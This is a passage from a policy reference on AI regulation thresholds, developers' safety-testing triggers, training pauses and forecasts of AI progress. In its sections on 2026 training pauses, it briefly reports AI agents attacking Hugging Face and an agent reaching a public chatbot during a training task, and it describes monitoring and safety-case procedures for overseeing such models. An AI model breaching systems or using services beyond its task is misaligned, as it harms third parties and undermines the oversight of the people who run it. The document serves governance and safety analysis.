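
That may change. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, and it went to two House committees (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would override only weaker state laws, but a week later she had not released new bill text. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement, which addresses Ball and Ramakrishnan's worry about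 automated research.

Democrats will control both chambers from January, and any bill that has not passed by then must be reintroduced. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects pressure for frontier safety rules but considers their scope and timing uncertain under divided government. Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have drafted their own bill.

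### Order 14409 and classified tests

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2 June 2026), directs agencies to develop a classified process for benchmarking AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes that determination after consulting other officials. The order gives no FLOP, revenue or spending figure. The agencies had 60 days, until 1 August according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

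The rest of the scheme is voluntary. A developer may ask whether a model it is developing would be covered. If so, the developer may give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may help choose those partners. The order also directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cyber defence tools, including covered models where appropriate. It states that the scheme does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

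But the government has other powers. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that Anthropic attributed a suspension of access to two of its models, from 12 June to 1 July, to US export controls. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* goes further, claiming that the administration regularly prevents model releases on "unspecified criteria". ARI is an advocacy group promoting its own blueprint for federal rules, so the claim needs independent support. Still, a voluntary test means less to a developer if the same government can block a model by another route without explaining why.

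IAPS, a think tank, welcomed the order partly because it starts to build institutions for testing frontier models. This is a benefit whatever the results of the gigawatt runs, because regulators can reuse a good test after training methods change.

### Three test cases

A small firm with a very efficient training method could train a model with 9×10^24 FLOP, just under the European threshold. If its method had the 12-fold advantage over DeepSeek's recipe that Microsoft claims for its own, the model would match one trained with DeepSeek's recipe on about 1.1×10^26 FLOP. At the prices implied by Magic's two runs, the training would cost $22 million to $28 million. Even if the firm spent another ten times that on staff and experiments, its total spending would be far below $1 billion. The spending test, the state laws and the FRONTIER Act would not cover it. The NSA could identify the model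 if it were good at hacking and either the firm submitted it or officials tested it after release. The NSA's test could easily miss a model that was dangerous mainly because of its knowledge of biology.

A large firm whose gains come from post-training is easier to cover. Ball and Ramakrishnan's clause would apply whatever mixture of pretraining, reinforcement learning and synthetic data the firm used. The state laws and the FRONTIER Act would apply once the operations they count passed 10^26, which could happen late if the firm relied on synthetic data. The mixture wouldn't matter under order 14409 either, because officials would test the resulting model. They would have to let it reason for long enough, since AISI found that fixed-budget tests can underestimate what agents can do.

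Suppose a developer trains a strong model with 3×10^26 FLOP and publishes a smaller model distilled from it. If distillation takes 3% of the original's compute, as it did for DistilBERT, the smaller model takes 9×10^24 FLOP. The FRONTIER Act requires the developer's safety framework to apply to "each frontier model", and the smaller one doesn't qualify. Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach could still cover it, because the company's duties would extend to all its risky activities. If an unrelated start-up distilled the strong model by collecting its answers, a company-based rule would help only if it required the original developer to detect and stop such copying. Officials can test published weights without permission, but nobody can recall copies already downloaded.

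| Trigger | Small, efficient firm | Large firm, post-training gains | Distilled open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion a year on AI research | Misses | Catches | Catches only if the distiller is large |
| 10^26 FLOP, then size tiers | Misses | Catches once counted compute passes the line | Usually misses |
| Classified cyber tests | May catch, for cyber only | May catch, for cyber only | May catch, perhaps only after release |

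### Objections, and what compute can still do

Spending, like compute, is a proxy for danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law uses proxies all the time, and that a company-based threshold would need changing less often because the leading companies change more slowly than their models. This is probably true if the purpose is to follow the leading companies, but a spending threshold meant to find everyone who could build a dangerous model would go out of date just as a compute threshold does. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, training that costs $1 billion now would cost about $111 million in two years, and falling chip prices would lower that figure further.

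Ball and Ramakrishnan have a stronger objection to capability triggers. Dangerous abilities may emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure, and a law that applies only to models with proven dangerous abilities gives developers a reason not to test for them. Order 14409 lets developers request a test early but doesn't require them to. A compute threshold would help because developers can calculate a run's FLOP count before it starts. Caputo adds that scaling laws gave governments a rough idea of what a run would produce, so they had time to prepare. If those predictions become unreliable, regulators can still use the FLOP count to decide when to schedule a test, provided the law makes the test compulsory.

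Keeping test questions secret stops developers from training their models on them, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the questions are good and the pass mark is sensible. Agencies could keep the tasks secret while publishing which abilities they test, how to challenge a result and how many models they designate. They should also add biological and loss-of-control tests, since a cyber test alone covers only part of the danger.

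Compulsory testing would hurt small developers most if they had to pay for it. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* says compute thresholds have the advantage of automatically sparing small developers, because the largest runs are so expensive. At Magic's prices, 10^26 FLOP costs roughly $250 million to $310 million. The government could pay to test models below 10^26 FLOP. Kumar and Manning's median forecasts imply about 84 released models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028, up from about 28 in April 2025. One testing agency could handle the roughly 15 new models a year. The small firm in the first case would still be below 10^25 FLOP, so officials would also need to test any model that scored unusually high on public benchmarks, whatever its compute.

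Congress could therefore keep compute as the first filter and add two other triggers. The law would cover any company that trains a model above 10^26 FLOP or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research, and officials could designate a smaller model for coverage after testing it. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention a related hybrid, in which a model's characteristics trigger duties for the whole company.

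If pretraining keeps improving models, the spending test would add few companies, because the largest spenders would also have the largest runs. The test would matter more if most gains came from post-training, especially for companies that rely on synthetic data. If most gains came from better algorithms, only designation based on tested capability would be likely to cover small firms. The FRONTIER Act's power to raise the compute threshold would be useful if returns fell across all three and models trained with more than 10^26 operations proved harmless. Trahan could make the threshold useful in the other cases by replacing "increase" with "adjust" in the clause on thresholds. She could also close the rest of the "Ilya loophole" by deleting the large tier's $50 million revenue condition.

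## When developers' safety plans call for new tests and safeguards

AI companies began to schedule safety tests by compute in 2023, around the time governments began to write compute thresholds. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy that September with help from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and OpenAI followed with a draft policy in December. In such a policy, a company states which dangerous abilities it will test for and which safeguards it will have ready before a model has those abilities. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR later counted twelve companies with published policies.

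### Tests tied to effective compute

The early schedules used effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency. A developer that uses twice as many FLOP and a recipe three times as efficient raises effective compute sixfold.

In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI planned to test models before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute more than doubled or there was a "major algorithmic breakthrough". To see the worst case, it would test versions fine-tuned for misuse, without safeguards. OpenAI would not release a model whose risk remained "high" after safeguards were added, and would stop developing one whose risk remained "critical".

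Anthropic's interval was longer. Before it rewrote its policy in 2026, it called for a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months' worth of further fine-tuning. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, first published in May 2024, had the longest compute interval, a sixfold increase, along with a test for every three months of fine-tuning progress. Google DeepMind said it was "aiming" for this schedule, and a critical post, *DeepMind’s “Frontier Safety Framework” is weak and unambitious*, pointed out that this was not a commitment.

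Google DeepMind set its safety margin equal to its testing interval. It designed its "early warning" tests to flag any model that could reach a dangerous capability with up to six times as much effective compute. If the danger begins at 60 units of effective compute, the warning applies from 10 units upward. A model at 9 units would pass, but its successor would be due for a test at 54 units, before it could reach 60. A developer that went from 9 units to 90 in one run without testing partway would get no warning.

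This reasoning assumes that a test can detect a dangerous ability several steps before it arrives. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* casts doubt on this by noting that in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute. Something else that changes the risk could therefore appear within a threefold increase, which makes OpenAI's twofold interval look wiser than Anthropic's.

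### How often the triggers fire

If a safety plan calls for new tests each time effective compute grows k-fold, and effective compute grows g-fold a year, the tests come due every 12 × ln k ÷ ln g months. When the compute used in training runs grows fivefold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, g is 15. If developers stop enlarging their runs, g falls to 3, or to 6 on Epoch AI's higher estimate of algorithmic progress.

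| Growth in a year | 2x trigger (OpenAI, 2023) | 4x trigger (Anthropic) | 6x trigger (Google DeepMind) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute 5x, algorithms 3x | 3.1 months | 6.1 months | 7.9 months |
| Compute flat, algorithms 3x | 7.6 months | 15.1 months | 19.6 months |
| Compute flat, algorithms 6x | 4.6 months | 9.3 months | 12 months |

If compute stayed flat, Anthropic's trigger would be reached about every 15 months instead of every six, even if reinforcement learning were improving its models faster than ever. The extra training behind OpenAI's o1 probably used less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, so even a total that included it would not have reached the twofold trigger.

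The total responds slowly even when reinforcement learning grows fast. In the earlier case, a developer starts with a hundredth as much reinforcement learning as pretraining and multiplies the reinforcement learning tenfold every four months. If the developer keeps the same base model and we ignore algorithmic progress, the total doubles only after eight months, when reinforcement learning has grown a hundredfold. The total reaches the fourfold trigger after about ten months and the sixfold trigger after about eleven.

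The time limits in Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's policies would have triggered new tests sooner. But at the same pace, reinforcement learning compute grows nearly sixfold in three months and about 32-fold in six, so a six-month limit is too long for a company expanding that quickly. OpenAI's draft had no time limit, although its trigger for major algorithmic breakthroughs would presumably have covered the discovery of reasoning models.

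The outcome also depends on how a developer calculates effective compute. Google DeepMind defined it as a measure of a model's performance that uses scaling laws to combine model size, data, algorithmic progress and compute. It roughly estimated that a sixfold increase in effective compute corresponds to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large. Published scaling laws mostly describe pretraining, so this measure could miss much of what reinforcement learning adds. If a developer instead calculated effective compute from the extra pretraining needed to produce the same benchmark scores, o1 might count as a tenfold increase, which would set off all three triggers.

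### What replaced them

OpenAI dropped the twofold trigger in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). It now tests before a deployment that has a plausible chance of reaching a dangerous capability level. Such deployments include every frontier model it plans to release, any agent that is a large advance, even if only OpenAI's staff use it, and updates or distilled models that turn out to be unexpectedly capable. Changing how an existing model is released, such as by publishing its weights, can also require new tests. OpenAI explained that reasoning methods could unlock new capabilities "without as much training as the previous paradigm", so it was releasing better models more often and needed automated tests that could keep up. Experts check the automated tests with slower, deeper examinations.

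The new rule is better suited to post-training but weaker during training. OpenAI will test a model partway through development only if its own forecasts suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release. The company still uses compute to comply with the law, since its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the models defined in California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act. In that document, OpenAI states that its Preparedness Framework does not depend on legal compute thresholds.

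The third version of Anthropic's policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview explains that the company now regularly publishes Risk Reports on its models. When it releases a model "significantly more capable" than those in the last report, it must publish an account of how the new model changes the analysis. This requirement depends on a judgement about capability at the time of release, not on a multiple of compute. It can cover capability gains from any source, but outsiders cannot work out in advance when it should apply.

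Google DeepMind has revised its safety framework several times, most recently in April 2026 with version 3.1. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the changes, welcomes the stricter security against insiders and well-resourced thieves but finds that the framework still relies on the company's own judgement, with little outside accountability.

### Planning for a large jump

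If pretraining keeps improving models, a single run could take a model past several of the old triggers. For example, a gigawatt cluster at the planning rate used earlier could spend 90 days training the successor to a 10^26 FLOP model with the same recipe. The new model would pass a twofold step in compute on about days 5, 11, 21, 42 and 85, a fourfold step on days 11 and 42, and a sixfold step only on day 16.

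A week of testing that began on day 5 would finish after the day-11 trigger, so the developer needs quick automated tests early in the run, when compute doubles every few days. Slower tests with human experts can wait until later, when each doubling takes weeks. The developer should also allow for the fact that mid-run tests are likely to understate what a given amount of compute can do, because a saved copy of an unfinished model can perform worse than a smaller model that finished training on the same amount.

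The whole run multiplies compute 34-fold, so a sixfold margin measured on the old model gives no assurance about the new one. Developers could forecast the new model's abilities from a series of smaller runs and prepare for the worst result they consider plausible. OpenAI's 2023 draft took this approach to security. If the company forecast that a model would reach "high" risk, it had to protect the weights by the time the model reached that level.

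OpenAI has since described another kind of safety margin, based on evidence instead of compute. When it cannot rule out that a model has reached a dangerous level, it sometimes treats the model as having reached it, even without direct evidence. This margin applies whatever caused the gain in capability, but only after OpenAI has tested the model.

Mythos Preview is the best public example of how a company handles a sudden jump in capability. Anthropic may have trained it with far more compute than its predecessors, and early signs during training suggested that it would be very capable. Anthropic worried that the model might damage the company's own systems, so for the first time it held a 24-hour alignment review before letting staff use a model widely. Staff gained access on 24 February, the day the new policy took effect, and Anthropic announced the model six weeks later.

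In testing, Mythos Preview found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic gave access only to partners that maintain important software, on condition that they use it for cyber security. It said that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this restriction, and that using the model internally had exposed problems in its safety processes. Anthropic tested the model before relying on it, though one day of review is little time for a model that was a larger advance than most of its predecessors. If testing had been tied only to public release, Anthropic could have used the model internally for six weeks before testing it.

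### Planning for steady gains from post-training

If post-training becomes the main source of improvement, developers may keep the same base model for a year while improving it almost continuously, and they would need to test it repeatedly. If reinforcement learning compute grows tenfold every four months, it doubles every five weeks, so testing at each doubling would mean about ten tests a year. Developers could automate these tests and examine the model more deeply every few months or whenever the automated scores rise unexpectedly.

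Under its policy, OpenAI generally expects a model it fine-tuned or distilled from one below its "High" level to need no extra safety measures, unless there is reason to believe that capability has increased significantly. That default made sense when fine-tuning added little capability, but after months of heavy reinforcement learning, the company should assume that capability has increased until a test shows otherwise.

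OpenAI's practice moved in this direction during 2026. In August it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tried smaller ones. The company cited its agents' attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that GPT-6 Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyber capability. It restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

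OpenAI's monitoring rules apply to all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a serious security breach is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the inference compute it covers, so a company that does more reinforcement learning must budget more compute for safety, even if its pretraining runs don't grow.

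Anthropic made a similar choice, pausing its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). In September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, which it says put it at a real competitive disadvantage. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch, links OpenAI's pause to a series of security incidents, including one in which an agent reached a public chatbot during a training task.

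Most of these pauses concerned what models did during training, and none was triggered by the size of a pretraining run. Separately, according to InfoCom, Anthropic delayed the pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any incident. At the 15-fold annual rate in the table, effective compute grows by a factor of about 1.4 in six weeks. The delay therefore gave safety work a little more time but did not limit how large the run could be.

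### Safety cases before a run continues

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI proposed a more systematic approach in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, stating that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It would like that documentation to become a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" and doubts that anyone can yet make them as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour.

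*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already argued that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and it counted training and fine-tuning as development. OpenAI's proposal adds a specific point when someone must make this argument.

卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, published on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes OpenAI's guidelines in detail. The documentation must cover how the training discourages bad behaviour, how the company isolates the model, and how it monitors the model's actions. An employee from another team then writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the documentation's argument, and the training team must answer it. Senior research and safety leaders review the result, and any one of them can veto the run. Training stops automatically if staff leave a priority alert unanswered for too long. If someone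 finds a flaw that undermines the argument, such as a new security vulnerability, OpenAI must be ready to pause every run that relies on it.

This procedure suits continuous post-training better than any compute multiple, because the argument can fail at any point, not only when total compute doubles. But OpenAI's own executives hold the vetoes, and the proposal lets the company decide what counts as "frontier". In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by its own staff, and another before release. The company also trains its frontier models without live internet access.

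### When algorithms lead, or progress slows

If better algorithms become the main source of progress, discoveries should prompt tests, and a discovery may take little compute. In a hypothetical example in OpenAI's 2023 draft, a safety team finds a much better way to prompt models, updates its projections, and concludes that a model still in training will become critically dangerous in cyber security within six months. OpenAI then stops training until it has adequate safeguards. The company removed this example in 2025, along with the reference to algorithmic breakthroughs. It still treats any single test result as a lower bound on what people might later get a model to do, and says it reassesses its tests as techniques change.

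Developers should restore the breakthrough clause and give it a numerical threshold that researchers can check. For example, the clause could require new tests on existing models as well as the next one when a method halves the compute needed to reach a given loss, or raises an agent's success rate by a set amount.

If all returns fall, developers can test less often and use a narrower safety margin, because doubling effective compute would add little capability. Evaluators could then spend more time testing whether safeguards still work against new kinds of misuse. A test every six months would still be worth keeping, mainly to check that progress has slowed.

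### Perplexity as a trigger

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a trigger that again depends on pretraining, but on its result instead of its size. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and its logarithm is the loss used throughout this reference. Developers would not cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

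Pachocki published OpenAI's log-perplexity figures for code that the company kept out of training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI began to see major new abilities in cyber security and mathematics below 0.8, and a model at about 0.76 started to solve open mathematical problems. The company expects further abilities of this kind between 0.68 and 0.70. If that is right, lower loss still makes frontier models more capable, which is some evidence that further pretraining remains useful. But the figures do not include the compute used for each model, so we cannot tell from them whether returns per tenfold increase in compute are holding.

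They also cannot show how far away the next limit is. With the illustrative exponent of 0.05 used earlier and no floor on the loss, reducing the loss from 0.76 to between 0.70 and 0.68 would take about 5 to 9 times as much effective compute. If the loss could never fall below 0.3, it would take about 16 to 46 times as much. Pachocki acknowledges that nobody knows the lowest achievable loss.

Perplexity has an advantage over effective compute as a trigger for new tests and safeguards, because a developer can measure it directly without guessing at algorithmic efficiency. It would reflect gains from a better pretraining recipe as well as from a bigger run. But it would miss most gains from reinforcement learning, and Pachocki concedes that step-by-step reasoning makes a model more capable without lowering its perplexity. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI therefore proposes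 combining perplexity with other evaluations, and it wants the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor the models.

Other companies would have difficulty using the measure because developers test on different texts and outsiders cannot verify figures that come from OpenAI's private code. Pachocki also did not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), which cites Reuters. If an independent body held a shared set of test texts and ran every developer's base model on it, the results would be comparable, but developers would have to let that body use their unreleased models.

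### Triggers that a company can rewrite

The standard criticism of all these rules is that companies can change the rules they are supposed to follow. OpenAI's twofold trigger lasted 16 months, and the change log in the 2025 framework lists twelve key changes without mentioning its removal. The framework also lets OpenAI adjust the safeguards it requires if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Semafor, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026), reported that the third version of Anthropic's policy dropped its pledge to pause development when safeguards were inadequate, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

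Companies can reply that they were right to drop the old triggers. If a law had fixed OpenAI's twofold rule in 2023, developers would now be timing their tests by a number that barely changed when o1 appeared. Companies can also point out that in 2026 they did more than their written policies required, as Anthropic did when it restricted Mythos Preview. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, says the company will keep taking its own safety measures while supporting shared industry standards, according to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*.

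The reply justifies changing the triggers, but not changing them without saying so. Good conduct in 2026 also doesn't commit a company to the same conduct in 2027, when it might lose more by pausing. OpenAI itself complains that it makes these decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards, which is a good argument for outside rules.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks and to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. But OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to meet the legal requirements and keeps its Preparedness Framework, which can go further, as a separate document. A company could therefore keep its most demanding triggers for new tests and safeguards outside the framework that the state enforces.

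Legislators could close this gap without choosing a number by requiring each developer's legal framework to state what triggers a new test during training, including at least one trigger for reinforcement learning and one based on elapsed time. A developer that wanted to replace a trigger would have to run the old and new ones side by side for six months and report any test that only the old one would have required.

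## How forecasts of AI progress should shift

Many forecasts of when AI will reach a given level of ability depend on how fast effective compute grows, as do the testing schedules in developers' safety plans. In a simple forecast, the wait is ln *M* ÷ ln *g* years, where *M* is the multiple of today's effective compute that the ability would need and *g* is the factor by which effective compute grows each year.

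Suppose, for illustration, that M is 1,000. At the earlier rates of fivefold annual growth in compute and threefold in algorithmic efficiency, g is 15 and the wait is 2.6 years. If developers stopped enlarging their runs, g would fall to 3 and the wait would be 6.3 years. Diminishing returns would raise M instead. If each tenfold increase in effective compute began to add half as much capability, the ability would require six tenfold increases instead of three and, with g still at 15, the wait would double to 5.1 years.

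Nobody can measure M in advance, so some forecasters concentrate on g, which they can estimate from chips, power and money. Others infer M from the trend in what AI systems can do.

### How long compute can keep growing

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware and scaling, has projected the size of the largest pretraining runs up to 2031. He estimates how much computing power a leading lab will have, guesses what share it will give to one run, and assumes the run lasts three months at 40% utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic.

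| Year of model | Power used for pretraining | Pretraining compute | Training tokens the run would ideally use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.3 GW | 1.3×10^27 FLOP | 160 trillion |
| 2027 | 1 GW | 6×10^27 FLOP | 350 trillion |
| 2028 | 3 GW | 2×10^28 FLOP | 900 trillion |
| 2031 | 11 GW | 2.2×10^29 FLOP | 3,000 trillion |

On this projection, the first models pretrained with a full gigawatt arrive in 2027. Nesov thinks the 2026 figure probably applies to Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released after Mythos Preview.

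Nesov also assumes that a lab has at most 200 trillion distinct tokens to train on, perhaps half of them text. A 2028 run would ideally use 4.5 times as many. He expects developers to make up half of that shortfall (on a logarithmic scale) by training on the data about twice, and the other half by building a model with about twice the ideal number of active parameters. After allowing for the shortage, he estimates that effective pretraining compute will grow about 20-fold between 2026 and 2028. He compares this with the step from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Mythos 5.

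Nesov expects the next step, from 2028 to 2031, to bring about two-thirds of the previous gain, spread over three years instead of two, because compute grows only 11-fold and the data shortage gets worse. Each year would then bring about 44% as much progress from pretraining as before. The 200 trillion figure is the weakest part of this projection, because developers keep their data private, and video or code from their own users could greatly enlarge the supply. Nesov adds that a new method could make the whole projection irrelevant at any time.

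Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives a different reason to expect slower growth. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15–20% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute had been growing about fourfold a year, and the world's total threefold. If two companies with a 20% share kept growing at OpenAI's pace, they would double their share in two and a half years and hold about 80% within five. After that, they could grow only as fast as the chip supply.

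To keep the labs' compute growing fourfold a year, the industry would have to more than double its spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up the whole economy dramatically.

It does not predict that progress will stall, because developers would still be adding chips. Suppose the world's stock of compute has just tripled in a year, spending then stops growing, and chips become 30% more cost-effective each year, the historical rate. The stock would grow about 1.9-fold the next year and 1.6-fold the year after. In the earlier illustration, compute growth of 1.6-fold a year would lengthen the wait from 2.6 years to 4.4.

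Under both arguments, the gigawatt runs of 2027 could produce large gains, but growth would slow around the end of the decade even if returns to pretraining hold perfectly. A good result in 2027 is therefore no reason to extend the current trend to 2031.

### Ord's argument about reinforcement learning

Toby Ord expects a slowdown sooner. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), he argued that reinforcement learning helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer reasoning, and that it improves answers of a fixed length too little to drive progress by itself. From benchmark data on OpenAI's reasoning models, he estimated that developers typically need 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute to match the gain from 100 times as much inference.

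At that rate, ten times as much reinforcement learning is worth about three times as much inference, or about 2.2 times as much pretraining by Ord's earlier rule of thumb. A tenfold increase adds little to total training compute only while reinforcement learning is a small share of it. Once reinforcement learning equals pretraining, a tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord concluded that most further gains would have to come from longer reasoning, which users pay for every time they ask a question. In a 2026 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, he expected appreciable slowing from 2027.

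A commenter on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* made a similar point about METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Horizons may have grown faster recently because reinforcement learning was catching up with pretraining in scale. If so, the catch-up happens once and brings the long-run trend forward by less than a year.

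Ord's ratio comes from one company's models over a short period, and a fixed ratio may be the wrong description. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) wrote in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* that the field had no equivalent of pretraining's scaling laws for predicting gains from reinforcement learning. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on experiments and fitted S-shaped curves to the results. On such a curve, a tenfold increase in compute improves performance a lot in the middle and very little near the top. Ord's ratio could therefore hold for a training recipe near its ceiling but not for the next recipe. Microsoft's claim of steady log-linear gains would fit the middle of such a curve.

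His other premise, that the growth of pretraining had stalled, looks much weaker than it did in 2025, mainly because of the perplexity figures in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to those figures, leaving out one internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. OpenAI expects further abilities at a loss of 0.70. Reaching that from 0.76 would take about five months at the new rate, compared with 2.7 years at the old one.

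Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the data as confirmation that pretraining still works. That is right about loss, but the returns per tenfold increase in compute remain unknown without figures for how much compute each model used. OpenAI attributes the improvement mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, without separating the two, and less of it to automation. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Ord suspects a measurement artefact. That is possible, since the test covers only one company's code and OpenAI may have changed how much code it trains on.

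gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, has a more ordinary explanation. This pseudonymous writer thinks that OpenAI had struggled to enlarge its pretraining runs for two years, then fixed the problems, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and used the compute it had built up in the meantime. If so, much of the steep fall is a backlog clearing, and forecasters should not extend it through 2027.

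### Forecasts based on task length, coding speed and revenue

The AI Futures Project, the group that wrote AI 2027, also forecasts in terms of effective compute, but it infers how much is needed from what AI systems can do. One of its milestones is the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months, and that his colleague Eli Lifland's had moved by a similar amount.

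A LessWrong reply about the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) called a solid trend in how much AI speeds up programmers much better evidence than the time-horizon trend. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, added this measure, called uplift, along with revenue. If programmers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the excess over normal speed is 0.5. Far from the Automated Coder milestone, that excess grows roughly exponentially in the model. The forecasters extend this trend to estimate how much effective compute the milestone would take. The model also includes trends in compute and in the number of human researchers.

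The AI Futures model already assumes growing compute, so the size of a gigawatt run would barely change its forecast, but the run's results could change it a lot. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* updated the forecast using results from Claude Mythos Preview, which gained as much in two months as Anthropic's earlier models had in six to nine. If that was a one-off jump, it brought later milestones forward by roughly four to seven months. If it was the start of a new trend, the effect is much larger. Time horizons had been doubling about every three months. With a doubling time of two months, the model forecasts a Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI that can do all the work of AI research, in August 2027, and with a doubling time of one month, in February 2027. The article treats the jump as a probable outlier but still puts roughly even odds on full automation of AI research before 2028.

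Forecasts changed most in November. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times) and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Ten days into the month, the AI Futures Project published an update, claiming in the title that the "intelligence explosion" will probably happen in 2027 after all. Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* reports that Lifland's median for the Superhuman AI Researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. The forecasters also put the chance of an AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65%. Their largest single reason was METR's estimate, which was about the speed of research inside one company, not the size of any training run.

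Mowshowitz agrees with the direction but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Others doubt that AI-driven research is the cause. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models appeared, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Anthropic's acceleration could be the same gain from reinforcement learning, a year later. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) found that the Anthropic data also fit a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, which leaves less acceleration to attribute to AI assistance.

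Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that real work is messier than benchmark tasks, and that between June and October 2026 the length of tasks that AI completed 80% of the time inside OpenAI grew far more slowly than the forecasts implied. A forecaster who infers M from benchmarks that overstate AI's abilities will set it too low. But his criticism is only weak evidence about the returns to pretraining, since a model could improve quickly and still struggle with badly specified work.

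### Faster research with the same compute

If AI systems speed up research enough, algorithms could keep improving quickly after compute stops growing. In the opening illustration, algorithmic progress would have to run about 2.5 times as fast to offset a complete freeze in training compute, because 3^2.5 is about 15.

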